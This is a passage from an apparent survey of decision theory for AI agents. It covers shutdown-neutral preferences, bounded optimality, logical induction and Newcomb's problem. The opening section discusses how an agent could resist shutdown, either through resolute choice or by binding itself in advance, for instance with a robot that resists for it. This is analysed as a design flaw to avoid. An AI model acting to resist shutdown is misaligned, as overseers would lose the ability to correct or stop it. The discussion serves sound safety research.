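A trader could charge the agent ten cents before the toss to lock in the plan to resist, and another ten cents after tails to release it. Under Neutrality+, each trade is an improvement at the time the agent makes it. But the agent ends up ten cents poorer on heads and twenty cents poorer on tails than if it had refused both offers. An agent that foresaw the second payment wouldn't make the first.

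The agent could also escape by planning to resist shutdown and carrying out that plan after tails, even though it would then prefer to allow shutdown. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Thornley recommends it as protection against the money pump that exploits gaps in preferences. Here it would defeat the purpose of the design, because the agent would resist shutdown.

Thornley recognizes that neutral agents have a reason to bind themselves in advance, for example by building a robot that will resist on their behalf. He expects this to be rare, because doing so uses resources, and the method that uses the fewest would usually be easy for people to notice. But an agent with enough resolve wouldn't need to build a robot. His narrower rule about rejected options avoids this problem because it only breaks ties, and there is no tie after tails. A designer therefore needs an agent that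 remembers what it has turned down but won't follow an old plan against its present preferences.

### Gaps in the preferences of the people it serves

Another argument for incomplete preferences starts from the user. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a machine that tries to maximize a person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them but must choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow.

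Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person with gaps in her preferences will look irrational to a machine that assumes her preferences are complete. This matters for safety because, in their model, a machine always stays under the supervision of a person it takes to be rational, but has less reason to defer to someone whose choices look like errors. A machine that can represent the gaps can recognize that she has made no error. The result concerns gaps in the person's preferences, so it doesn't justify gaps in the machine's own.

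For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues drop continuity rather than completeness. They give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the machine's task, so that no gain on the task could justify evading shutdown. This avoids the POST-agent's lack of preference between short and long trajectories, but it creates a problem when outcomes are uncertain. A machine that ranks lotteries first by their chance of obedience, and uses the task only to break ties, will give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely.

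## An agent with limited computing power

The theory assumes that an agent that maximizes reward and one with gaps in its preferences can both work out their best option instantly and without using any resources. Real machines take time to compute, and the world changes while they do it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that rationality requires such a machine to run the best program it can, even if that program does not always choose the best act.

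### Why no machine can always choose the best act

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent by what it does at each moment, given everything it has observed so far. While the agent is still thinking, it does nothing. A perfectly rational agent's behaviour has the highest expected utility of any behaviour described in this way. But a given machine may be unable to produce that behaviour on time, whatever program it runs.

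In tournament chess, a program that searches every line of play to the end will find the best move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose when its clock runs out. Russell and Subramanian call such a program "calculatively rational" because it eventually returns the answer that would have been right when it began.

The obvious fix is to make the agent account for the resources that thinking uses. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. Such an agent chooses the combination of deliberation and action with the highest expected utility, after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating.

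### Reasoning about how long to reason

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) shows that this leads to a regress, using the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She could simply pick an amount, or she could first choose a method for working one out. Choosing a method also takes thought, so she might first choose a way of comparing methods. Each new level includes effort that the level below left out, and there is always another level.

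*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) expresses the problem in symbols. Let U(π) be the utility of a policy π and C(π) the penalty for the computation needed to evaluate it. An agent that takes this penalty into account maximizes U(π) − C(π). But this is another function to maximize over every policy. Evaluating it also takes computation, and the new problem is usually harder than the original.

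Some theorists have tried to prove that the series of problems converges after infinitely many levels, so that a rational agent should solve the problem at the limit. Thorstad doubts that this problem has much to do with the ones limited agents face. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that the agent should at some point stop deliberating and do something satisfactory. That is sensible advice, but an agent that stops deliberating may not act satisfactorily.

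Thorstad's solution is to treat how to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a method as separate problems, each with its own best answer. A limited agent faces these problems only at the first few levels, because it has no real options at higher ones. Even if it did face a problem at the twelfth level, its best option there would probably be to do nothing.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by shifting the standard to whole programs, which a designer can choose before the agent has any decisions to make. The program may include some reasoning about how long to reason, if this is worth the time it takes.

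### Rating programs

Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in E. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest such value:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M.

The formula doesn't need a separate penalty for thinking, because V already includes whatever happens while the machine thinks. A chess program that runs out of time, for example, gets the score for a lost game. There is always at least one best program, since the machine can run only finitely many. But finding one is hard, because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays chess best.

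They solve a smaller problem, in which a machine reads addresses on letters and drops each letter into a bin. It has to deal with one letter before the next arrives. Suppose it has three neural networks for reading addresses. Network A takes 2 seconds and is right 20% of the time, B takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and C takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it does, the machine uses the answer of the best network that has finished. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and any other result scores 0.

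| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A, then C | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

If the machine runs A and then B, it has A's answer from second 2 to second 7 and B's answer from then on. Adding C would change nothing, because C would finish after 14 seconds. So B alone and "A, then B" are both bounded-optimal, and the most accurate network is not worth running. On a machine twice as fast, C would finish in 3.5 seconds and score 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, while B would score only 0.375. No sequence would beat C, so the rational program depends on the machine's speed even when the letters and the goal are the same.

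Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter with 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, the slower ones being more accurate. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better without extra computing power. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable, because the quick networks gave it an answer to fall back on.

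With 40 networks, there are about a trillion possible sequences, even after discarding those that run a more accurate network before a less accurate one. The researchers' algorithm finds the best in roughly a million steps. The designer runs this search once, so the sorter never has to. The formula defines the best program whether or not anyone finds it, so the standard doesn't create a regress, even though the designer's time is also limited and one could ask how long the designer should search.

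Limits on memory can matter as much as limits on speed. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. When unlimited agents play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. They would defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. But a program with fewer internal states than there are rounds can't count to the last one. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that near-complete cooperation can be an equilibrium for programs with little enough memory.

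### Allowing for a faster machine

As the sorter shows, a bounded-optimal program may stop being optimal when somebody upgrades the processor. A proof about one machine may therefore be worth little, and for large programs such proofs are hard to find at all. Computer scientists have the same difficulty when they compare algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Asymptotic bounded optimality does this for agents. A program l has it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

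V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E) for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀.

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, n measures how complex an environment is, and V* is the program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity. Once environments are complex enough, the program needs only a faster machine to match the worst-case performance of any rival, and the design is sound if k is small.

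The looser standard also allows one program to cope with any kind of time pressure. A designer who doesn't know how often letters will arrive can build a universal program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three networks, this means running nothing, then A, then A again, then C. On a machine four times as fast, A first finishes after 0.5 seconds and C after 2.75. On the original machine, "A, then B" has A's answer after 2 seconds and B's after 7, so the universal program on the faster machine always has an answer at least as good.

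A fourfold speed-up is enough because each deadline in the series is twice the one before. Whatever the real deadline is, the series contains one that is at least as long but less than twice as long. The deadlines up to and including that one add up to less than twice its length, just as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 is less than 16. Each program finishes within its own deadline, so together they would take less than four times the real deadline on the original machine.

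The faster machine is a generous allowance. On the original machine, the universal program wouldn't finish C until second 11, so it would score only 0.16, while the best program scores 0.25. A post office with one slow sorter should therefore not use the universal program. Asymptotic bounded optimality is a good way to compare designs, but it doesn't show that an agent is making the best use of the machine it has.

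### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require a description of the machine. The agent has a default behaviour Q, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P, and the agent pays for the change. It should choose P to maximize

F(P) = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

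The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far P has moved from Q, using natural logarithms, and α sets the price, with a larger α making deliberation cheaper. Ortega and colleagues derive this price from a model in which the agent searches by drawing possibilities at random. Narrowing the search to half the possibilities always costs the same amount, however many remain. The best probabilities are

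P(x) = Q(x)e^(αU(x)) ÷ Σ Q(y)e^(αU(y)).

Suppose there are two options, with utilities of 1 and 0. The default is to toss a coin between them, and α is 1. The formula then gives the better option a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73:

| Probability of the better option | Expected utility | Price | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
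| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Always taking the better option is worse than not deliberating at all. When deliberation takes less computation, the agent takes the better option more often, but never with certainty. If α is 5, it does so 99.3% of the time. Each additional percentage point adds the same amount of expected utility, but the computation needed per point rises without limit as the worse option's probability approaches zero. In standard theory, a random choice can never beat the best option.

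An agent can make such choices without calculating the formula. It draws an option from its default distribution and accepts it with probability e^(α(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. It ends up with the better option 73% of the time and needs about one and a half draws on average. The number of draws doesn't grow with the number of options if the proportion of good ones stays the same, so the method is attractive for problems like finding a long straw in an enormous pile. A quantilizer also picks at random from the better part of a default distribution, but to limit harm rather than save effort.

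The two-option example also shows a weakness in the proposal. An agent that already knows the utilities of its only two options has finished deliberating, so it would be silly to toss a weighted coin instead of taking the better one. Randomizing is best only if reaching certainty takes as much computation as the formula implies. That much computation is plausible when the hard part is finding good options, but the theory also assumes that a single number, α, can represent every limit on the agent.

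Ortega and colleagues answer the regress by proposing that the agent doesn't reason about the resources its reasoning uses. It tries to maximize utility until it runs out of resources, at a moment it can't foresee. To an observer, it then looks as if the agent had been balancing utility against resource use all along.

### Plans that stay settled

An agent can also save computation by not reconsidering its earlier decisions. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe an architecture for such an agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Once the agent has decided to attend a meeting, it works out how to get there and ignores options that would make it miss the meeting. Its plans can leave details open, so it may decide now to buy a book and choose a route to the shop later. Pollock's *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* makes the related argument that a realistic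 agent can't aim to find optimal plans.

In the architecture, a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans before the agent weighs them. The filter has to be much cheaper to run than the weighing, so it might only check whether two activities overlap in time. An override lets a conflicting option through if it meets certain conditions, such as promising a large saving. The argument for keeping plans settled runs as follows:

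1. Weighing options takes time, during which the agent can't do other useful things and the world may change.
2. Plans save time only if the agent doesn't weigh their merits again whenever it learns something new.
3. So an agent with limited time should leave its plans alone by default, and reconsider them only when it learns the kind of thing that usually makes reconsidering worthwhile.

The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to replace the one in a broken display. If it finds that somebody has just turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because turning the contrast up is far cheaper. If it finds that the old tube can be repaired, it may think for a long time before concluding that repair is slightly better, and so waste more time than the repair saves. Or it may notice a slightly better spare tube on the site and ignore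 it. The result is a worse repair, but Rosie may have been right not to stop and compare the tubes.

No setting of the override avoids every mistake, because a robot that reconsiders more readily misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an agent deliberated about a conflicting option only when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, its designer might as well have it switch to that option without deliberating.

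This argument doesn't apply to an agent with unlimited computing power, which could recalculate its best option at every instant. But Bratman (1992) argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that stable plans are also useful because other people can rely on them. You are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such arrangements. Even an agent with unlimited computing power might therefore need fairly stable plans if it had to cooperate with others.

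### Foolish acts by good programs

The best available program can still do something foolish. Thorstad imagines someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast, and she takes the first one that meets all four conditions. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, called this method satisficing. It saves effort, but it may lead her to reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and then book a barely satisfactory one for $149. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind.

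Simon held that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense when it results from appropriate deliberation, so her booking would be rational. Thorstad objects that this standard is too lenient. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Trusting quick answers may be a good policy overall, since checking all of them would take too long, but that doesn't make the answer of 10 cents rational.

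Another reply lowers the standard for acts, so that any satisfactory act is rational. But then a homeowner could rationally accept the lower of two offers for her house because it was good enough, even if accepting the higher one involved no delay or risk.

Thorstad concludes that we should judge the method and the act separately. The hotel guest used a rational method and made an irrational booking. These judgments are consistent because the time and effort of deliberating matter when we compare methods but not when we compare rooms. Bounded optimality fits this view well because it is a standard for programs and doesn't imply that everything a good program does is rational.

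The objection is harder to answer if the agent can see that it is about to do something foolish. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart similarly argued that if the only reason to follow a moral rule is that it has good consequences, then following it when breaking it would clearly be better is "rule-worship". Bratman accepts this point for people who reflect on their reasons. He thinks such a person should reconsider a plan when doing so is obviously worth the effort, unless she has grounds to distrust her own judgement.

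Bratman suspects that a designer of machines need not make the same exception. The designer can choose whichever policy works best in the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep to an obviously bad plan. That would be reasonable if checking for obvious exceptions took more time than it saved. But if the machine can assess its own reasons, it will have no good answer to Smart, so the designer's best policy may be one that the machine can't defend to itself.

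### A standard for designers

One might object that bounded optimality is useful only to designers. A mail sorter doesn't choose its own program, so it can't follow advice to run a better one. Russell and Subramanian largely accept this. They use the utility function to define the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it.

However, a norm can be a sound basis for judging an agent even if the agent can't use it as a guide. For example, we can judge a choice by its expected utility even when the person made it by a rule of thumb. Some agents can also apply part of the standard to themselves. Bratman and colleagues suggest that Rosie could make its override harder to trigger when it notices it is wasting time, and easier when it notices missed opportunities.

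Recent work on AI agents applies the same idea without looking for the best possible program. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) compares the effort an agent uses on a task with the minimum necessary, which might show that the agent used five times the effort required. On this view, gathering every piece of context before a trivial task is irrational, not just cautious, because it ignores the effort that deliberation takes. The evaluator has to know the minimum, which the agent usually doesn't. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had.

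### The same program in a different place

The formula for bounded optimality includes the environment as well as the machine. The sorter should run network B if letters arrive exactly every six seconds, and network C if they arrive exactly every eight. So two identical sorters in different post offices could differ in how rational they are. The view that rationality depends on the environment in this way is called ecological rationality. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad defends bounded norms against critics who think they depend too much on context.

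Most versions of ecological rationality are externalist, meaning that an agent's rationality can depend on facts it has no access to. Suppose letters have arrived every eight seconds for years, and one night the post office changes the interval to six without warning. An externalist may have to accept the odd conclusion that a sorter running C was rational yesterday and is irrational today, although neither the sorter nor its observations have changed.

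In *Ecological rationality without externalism* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), Thorstad argues that rationality can depend on the environment without being externalist, and applies his account to people in poverty traps. His 2022 paper describes a mother who borrows too much while she is busy working out how to pay for food and electricity. Concentrating on urgent problems may be a sensible use of limited attention in her situation, even though it leads to a loan she can't repay.

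Russell and Subramanian's formula fits either view, because E may be a set of environments with probabilities. If those probabilities are the actual frequencies, the sorter becomes irrational as soon as the frequencies change. If they are what the evidence supports, it remains rational until there is evidence of the change. A post office deciding whether to replace the sorter's program needs the actual frequencies, but they are a poor basis for accusing anyone of bad reasoning. The sorter has no beliefs about when letters will arrive, so if rationality depends on evidence, it must be the designer's evidence.

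## An agent that is uncertain about mathematics

Rating a program by its results on a given machine does not settle what the program should believe while it is still calculating. Suppose an agent wonders whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, and has no time to work it out. A credence of 1/10 seems right, because there are ten possible digits and the agent has no reason to favour any of them, but that credence is incoherent under the standard theory.

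### No room for a guess

The definition of π determines its 87,653rd digit, so the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is either a theorem or the negation of one. The standard theory requires probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a probability of 1/10 is wrong either way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A theorem follows from anything, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A coherent agent must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

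Anyone who has computed the digit can also make a guaranteed profit by betting with the agent at its own odds. An ordinary Dutch book exposes a conflict among the agent's credences, but this one shows only that the agent has done less arithmetic than the bookmaker.

Conditionalization doesn't help when the agent does the calculation and gets a 7. The agent has learned a theorem, which a coherent agent already gave probability 1, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing. The rule was made for observations, such as seeing how a coin landed, whereas an agent that does a calculation learns only what already followed from things it knew.

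Scientists learn this way too. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity, which explains it. They counted the old observation as strong evidence for the new theory, although a perfect Bayesian would have taken it into account from the start. Mathematicians also have evidence that falls short of proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which concerns primes that differ by two. The standard theory gives them no way to work out how much more confident to be.

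One repair is to require that B be at least as probable as A only once the agent has proved that A implies B. This permits the credence of 1/10, but it also permits 9/10, because it does not constrain credences before the proof.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no program can compute probabilities that obey the addition rule and give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1. If one could, we could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation, whichever still had a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. This would give a consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies no program can produce. A program can at best output a series of guesses that eventually settles on such probabilities. A defender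 of the standard theory might treat certainty in every theorem as an ideal that programs can approach in this way, but Mercier and colleagues consider such guesses useless to finite beings, who can never tell how close the current guess is.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues start from the ban on sure loss and weaken it until a program can comply. Their setting has three parts:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
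- A market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence on every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.
- Traders are programs that place orders each day after seeing the prices. A trader's computing time on day n may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and the size of its orders must change smoothly with the prices.

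To decide whether a trader is winning, we value its cash and shares in every "world" that is still open. A world labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is open on day n if it makes every theorem published so far true. Let Tᵢ be the trader's order on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(X) be the value of X in world W. The trader exploits the market if the numbers

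W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W open on day n,

never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. In other words, it can win without limit while risking only a bounded loss. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

Valuing shares in every open world lets traders profit from sentences that nobody can prove or refute. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every open world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only when a proof appeared would merely predict which sentences are provable. In a logical inductor, an unprovable sentence can keep a positive price, and the prices of a sentence and its negation approach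 a total of $1.

### A trader that spots a pattern

Suppose a slow program outputs an even number for every input, but there is no general proof that it does. Each Monday, trading opens on a new sentence of the form "the output for input n is even", and by Sunday somebody has run the program and confirmed it. One trader has noticed the pattern and, at price p, orders 1 − p shares. A sceptical trader expects odd and even outputs equally often and orders 0.5 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. Each has a budget of $1.

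The market sets the price at which the orders cancel. The orders add up to 1.5 − 2p shares, which is zero when p is 0.75. The first trader buys a quarter of a share from the sceptic for 18.75 cents. On Sunday that quarter share is worth 25 cents, so the first trader gains 6.25 cents and the sceptic loses the same amount. After 16 weeks the sceptic has lost its whole dollar and has to stop. Only the order for 1 − p shares remains, and it is zero only at a price of $1. From then on, the market assigns each new sentence a probability of 1 on Monday, six days before anyone has checked it.

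If the price had stayed at 75 cents, a trader of the first kind would have gained 6.25 cents a week forever while never risking more than 18.75 cents. The criterion forbids this, so any logical inductor must learn the pattern.

The full algorithm does the same with infinitely many traders. It works down a list of every efficiently computable trader, admitting one more each day and giving later ones less weight. It scales down any order that could cost a trader more than its remaining budget. It then adds up the orders and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Those gains total less than $1 over all time. If any trader could exploit the market, the combination would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and exceed this limit, so no trader can.

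Such prices always exist because orders change smoothly as prices change. One way to adjust prices is to raise the price of everything the combined trader wants to buy and lower the price of everything it wants to sell. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the only trades the trader could want are buying at $1 or selling at $0, and neither can make a profit. If orders could jump suddenly, such prices might not exist. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit whatever the price was.

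### What the criterion guarantees

The argument for each guarantee is that some trader could exploit a market that lacked it. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices the market settles on are fully coherent, with every theorem at 1, every contradiction at 0, and the addition rule satisfied.

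Coherence in the limit is not impressive by itself. A program could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 whenever a proof turned up. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. For any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are, the market's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

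When there is no usable pattern, the prices approach the right frequencies. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the market will eventually give each one a probability of about 1/10 of being a 7. The standard theory rules out that credence. The prices also come to reflect how sentences constrain one another. If a program can output only 0, 1 or 2, the probabilities of the three outputs will come to sum to about 1 for each new input, even while the market can't identify the correct output.

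A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, its probability for a sentence, given that it will later be more than 95% confident in that sentence, is at least about 95%. The exceptions are sentences about those later beliefs. Suppose a friend with a brain scanner asks how confident you are that "at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". Becoming sure that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa. A logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such claims approach 80% so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% they will fall on.

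### What it leaves open

None of this guarantees good beliefs on any particular day. We could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a limited amount from one bad day. No program can compute how long each theorem's price will take to approach $1, either. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any price below $1, a day after which the sentence would stay above that price if it were a theorem. We could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which its price was lower than a theorem's could be by then. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles somewhere below $1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

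Mercier and colleagues' complaint about guesses that settle only eventually therefore applies to a logical inductor's limiting beliefs. The guarantee about patterns partly answers this complaint because it concerns the price of the nth sentence on day n rather than in the limit. But the guarantee also holds only for large enough n, and no general method can determine how large n must be.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. An engineer therefore can't use the theory to predict how well a given machine will reason.

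### From belief to choice

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain why an agent that uses a logical inductor's prices as its credences and maximizes expected utility runs into trouble with claims about what would have happened if it had chosen differently. If the agent never takes an option, it never finds out whether its beliefs about that option were right. Their own theory compares predictions only with rewards that the agent has actually received.

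The agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and attach a figure to it, the "promise". The agent is rational by this theory if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
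- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests, must fall without limit on the occasions when the agent rejects it.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Each decision concerns a new digit, and the agent can't predict the digits better than chance. Consider three hypotheses:

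| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | Expected record after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.7 | 0.5 | −20 |

Following the first hypothesis always yields the promised reward, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.6 or more. Since the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average, which it can do only by taking the sure payment almost every time. It can reject the third hypothesis but must still test it occasionally. If the sure payment were only 0.4, the second hypothesis would force the agent's estimate up to at least 0.49, and the agent would have to bet on the digit almost every time. In both cases, the standard theory recommends only that the agent compute the digit.

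Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much goes broke, but small allowances let it bid again. These allowances shrink towards zero, so they hardly affect the agent's average reward. But each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited sum, so no hypothesis is permanently shut out.

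If one option in each decision guarantees some minimum reward, and a quick calculation can establish this, the agent will average at least that much in the long run. It therefore avoids sure losses, but only in the limit. It considers only the reward from the present decision, not the effects on later ones. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, makes the best use of its machine from the start, but it is usually hard to find, whereas the auction is a general method that may do badly for a long time. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best way to use, say, ten hours of computing on whatever problem an agent might meet.

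### One norm or many

Both theories keep the ban on sure loss only against opponents of limited computing power. A credence of 1/10 in each possible value of the 87,653rd digit of π is sensible for someone with a pencil but careless for a program that could compute the digit in a moment. A single norm can explain both verdicts: an agent should not let any bettor from a class C win from it without limit while risking only a bounded loss. The standard ban is the case where C includes every possible bettor and even one sure loss counts as a failure. On this reading, an agent's construction affects only which bettors belong in C.

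An agent's own computing power comes close to determining C, and therefore the standard the agent should meet. C can't include every bettor with the same computing power as the agent, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent always needs more computing power than the hypotheses it covers, though the extra power can be very small. Without it, a hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and predict the maximum reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so the hypothesis would never build up the record of failures that would justify rejecting it.

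These classes depend on how fast computing time grows from one day to the next and ignore constant factors, so a laptop and a machine a million times faster belong to the same class. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they note that a stricter limit on traders would give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. So the theories don't really set different norms for the person with the pencil and the program, and they don't determine whether either one's belief about a single digit on a single day is rational.

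Both theories are just as lenient about plain mistakes. An agent whose credences in A and not-A sum to more than 1 violates neither theory unless the losses this allows continue forever. To criticize the agent now, we need a norm that applies at a given moment and takes little computation to follow. Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring one: an agent that has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, should be certain of B. This requires a single step of reasoning rather than knowledge of every theorem. Requiring the credences in A and not-A to sum to 1 is just as undemanding, and there seems to be no reason for either requirement to depend on how fast an agent computes, provided it can take the step.

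## An agent whose choices can be predicted

An agent that is uncertain about mathematics may not know what its own program will output until it finishes the calculation. Someone with a copy of the program and a faster machine can find out first. If that person has already acted on the result, the agent's situation partly depends on a choice it hasn't made yet. Savage's theory doesn't cover such cases, because it requires the state of the world to be independent of the agent's act. The theories that do cover them disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting otherwise.

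### Newcomb's problem and three theories

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in box B if she expected one-boxing, or left it empty if she expected two-boxing.

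Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories of what to do. As MacAskill (2019) sets them out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, all three value an act A by the same kind of sum:

V(A) = Σ P_A(S) × u(A, S)

Here S ranges over the possible states of the world, u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P_A(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does A. The theories differ in how they make that supposition:

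- Evidential decision theory holds nothing fixed. P_A(S) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A, so the agent revises all its beliefs as if it had just learned that it would do A.
- Causal decision theory holds fixed everything that the act doesn't cause, including the past.
- Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent supposes that this function returns A. It holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on that output, either causally or logically.

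Yudkowsky and Soares explain logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator.

Let p be the agent's credence that box B is full. If the predictor works by modelling the agent, the values in dollars are:

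| Theory | Take only B | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Causal | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| Functional | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 |

Evidential theory favours one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability R, one-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so one-boxing is worth more when R is above 0.5005. Causal theory favours two boxes however accurate she is.

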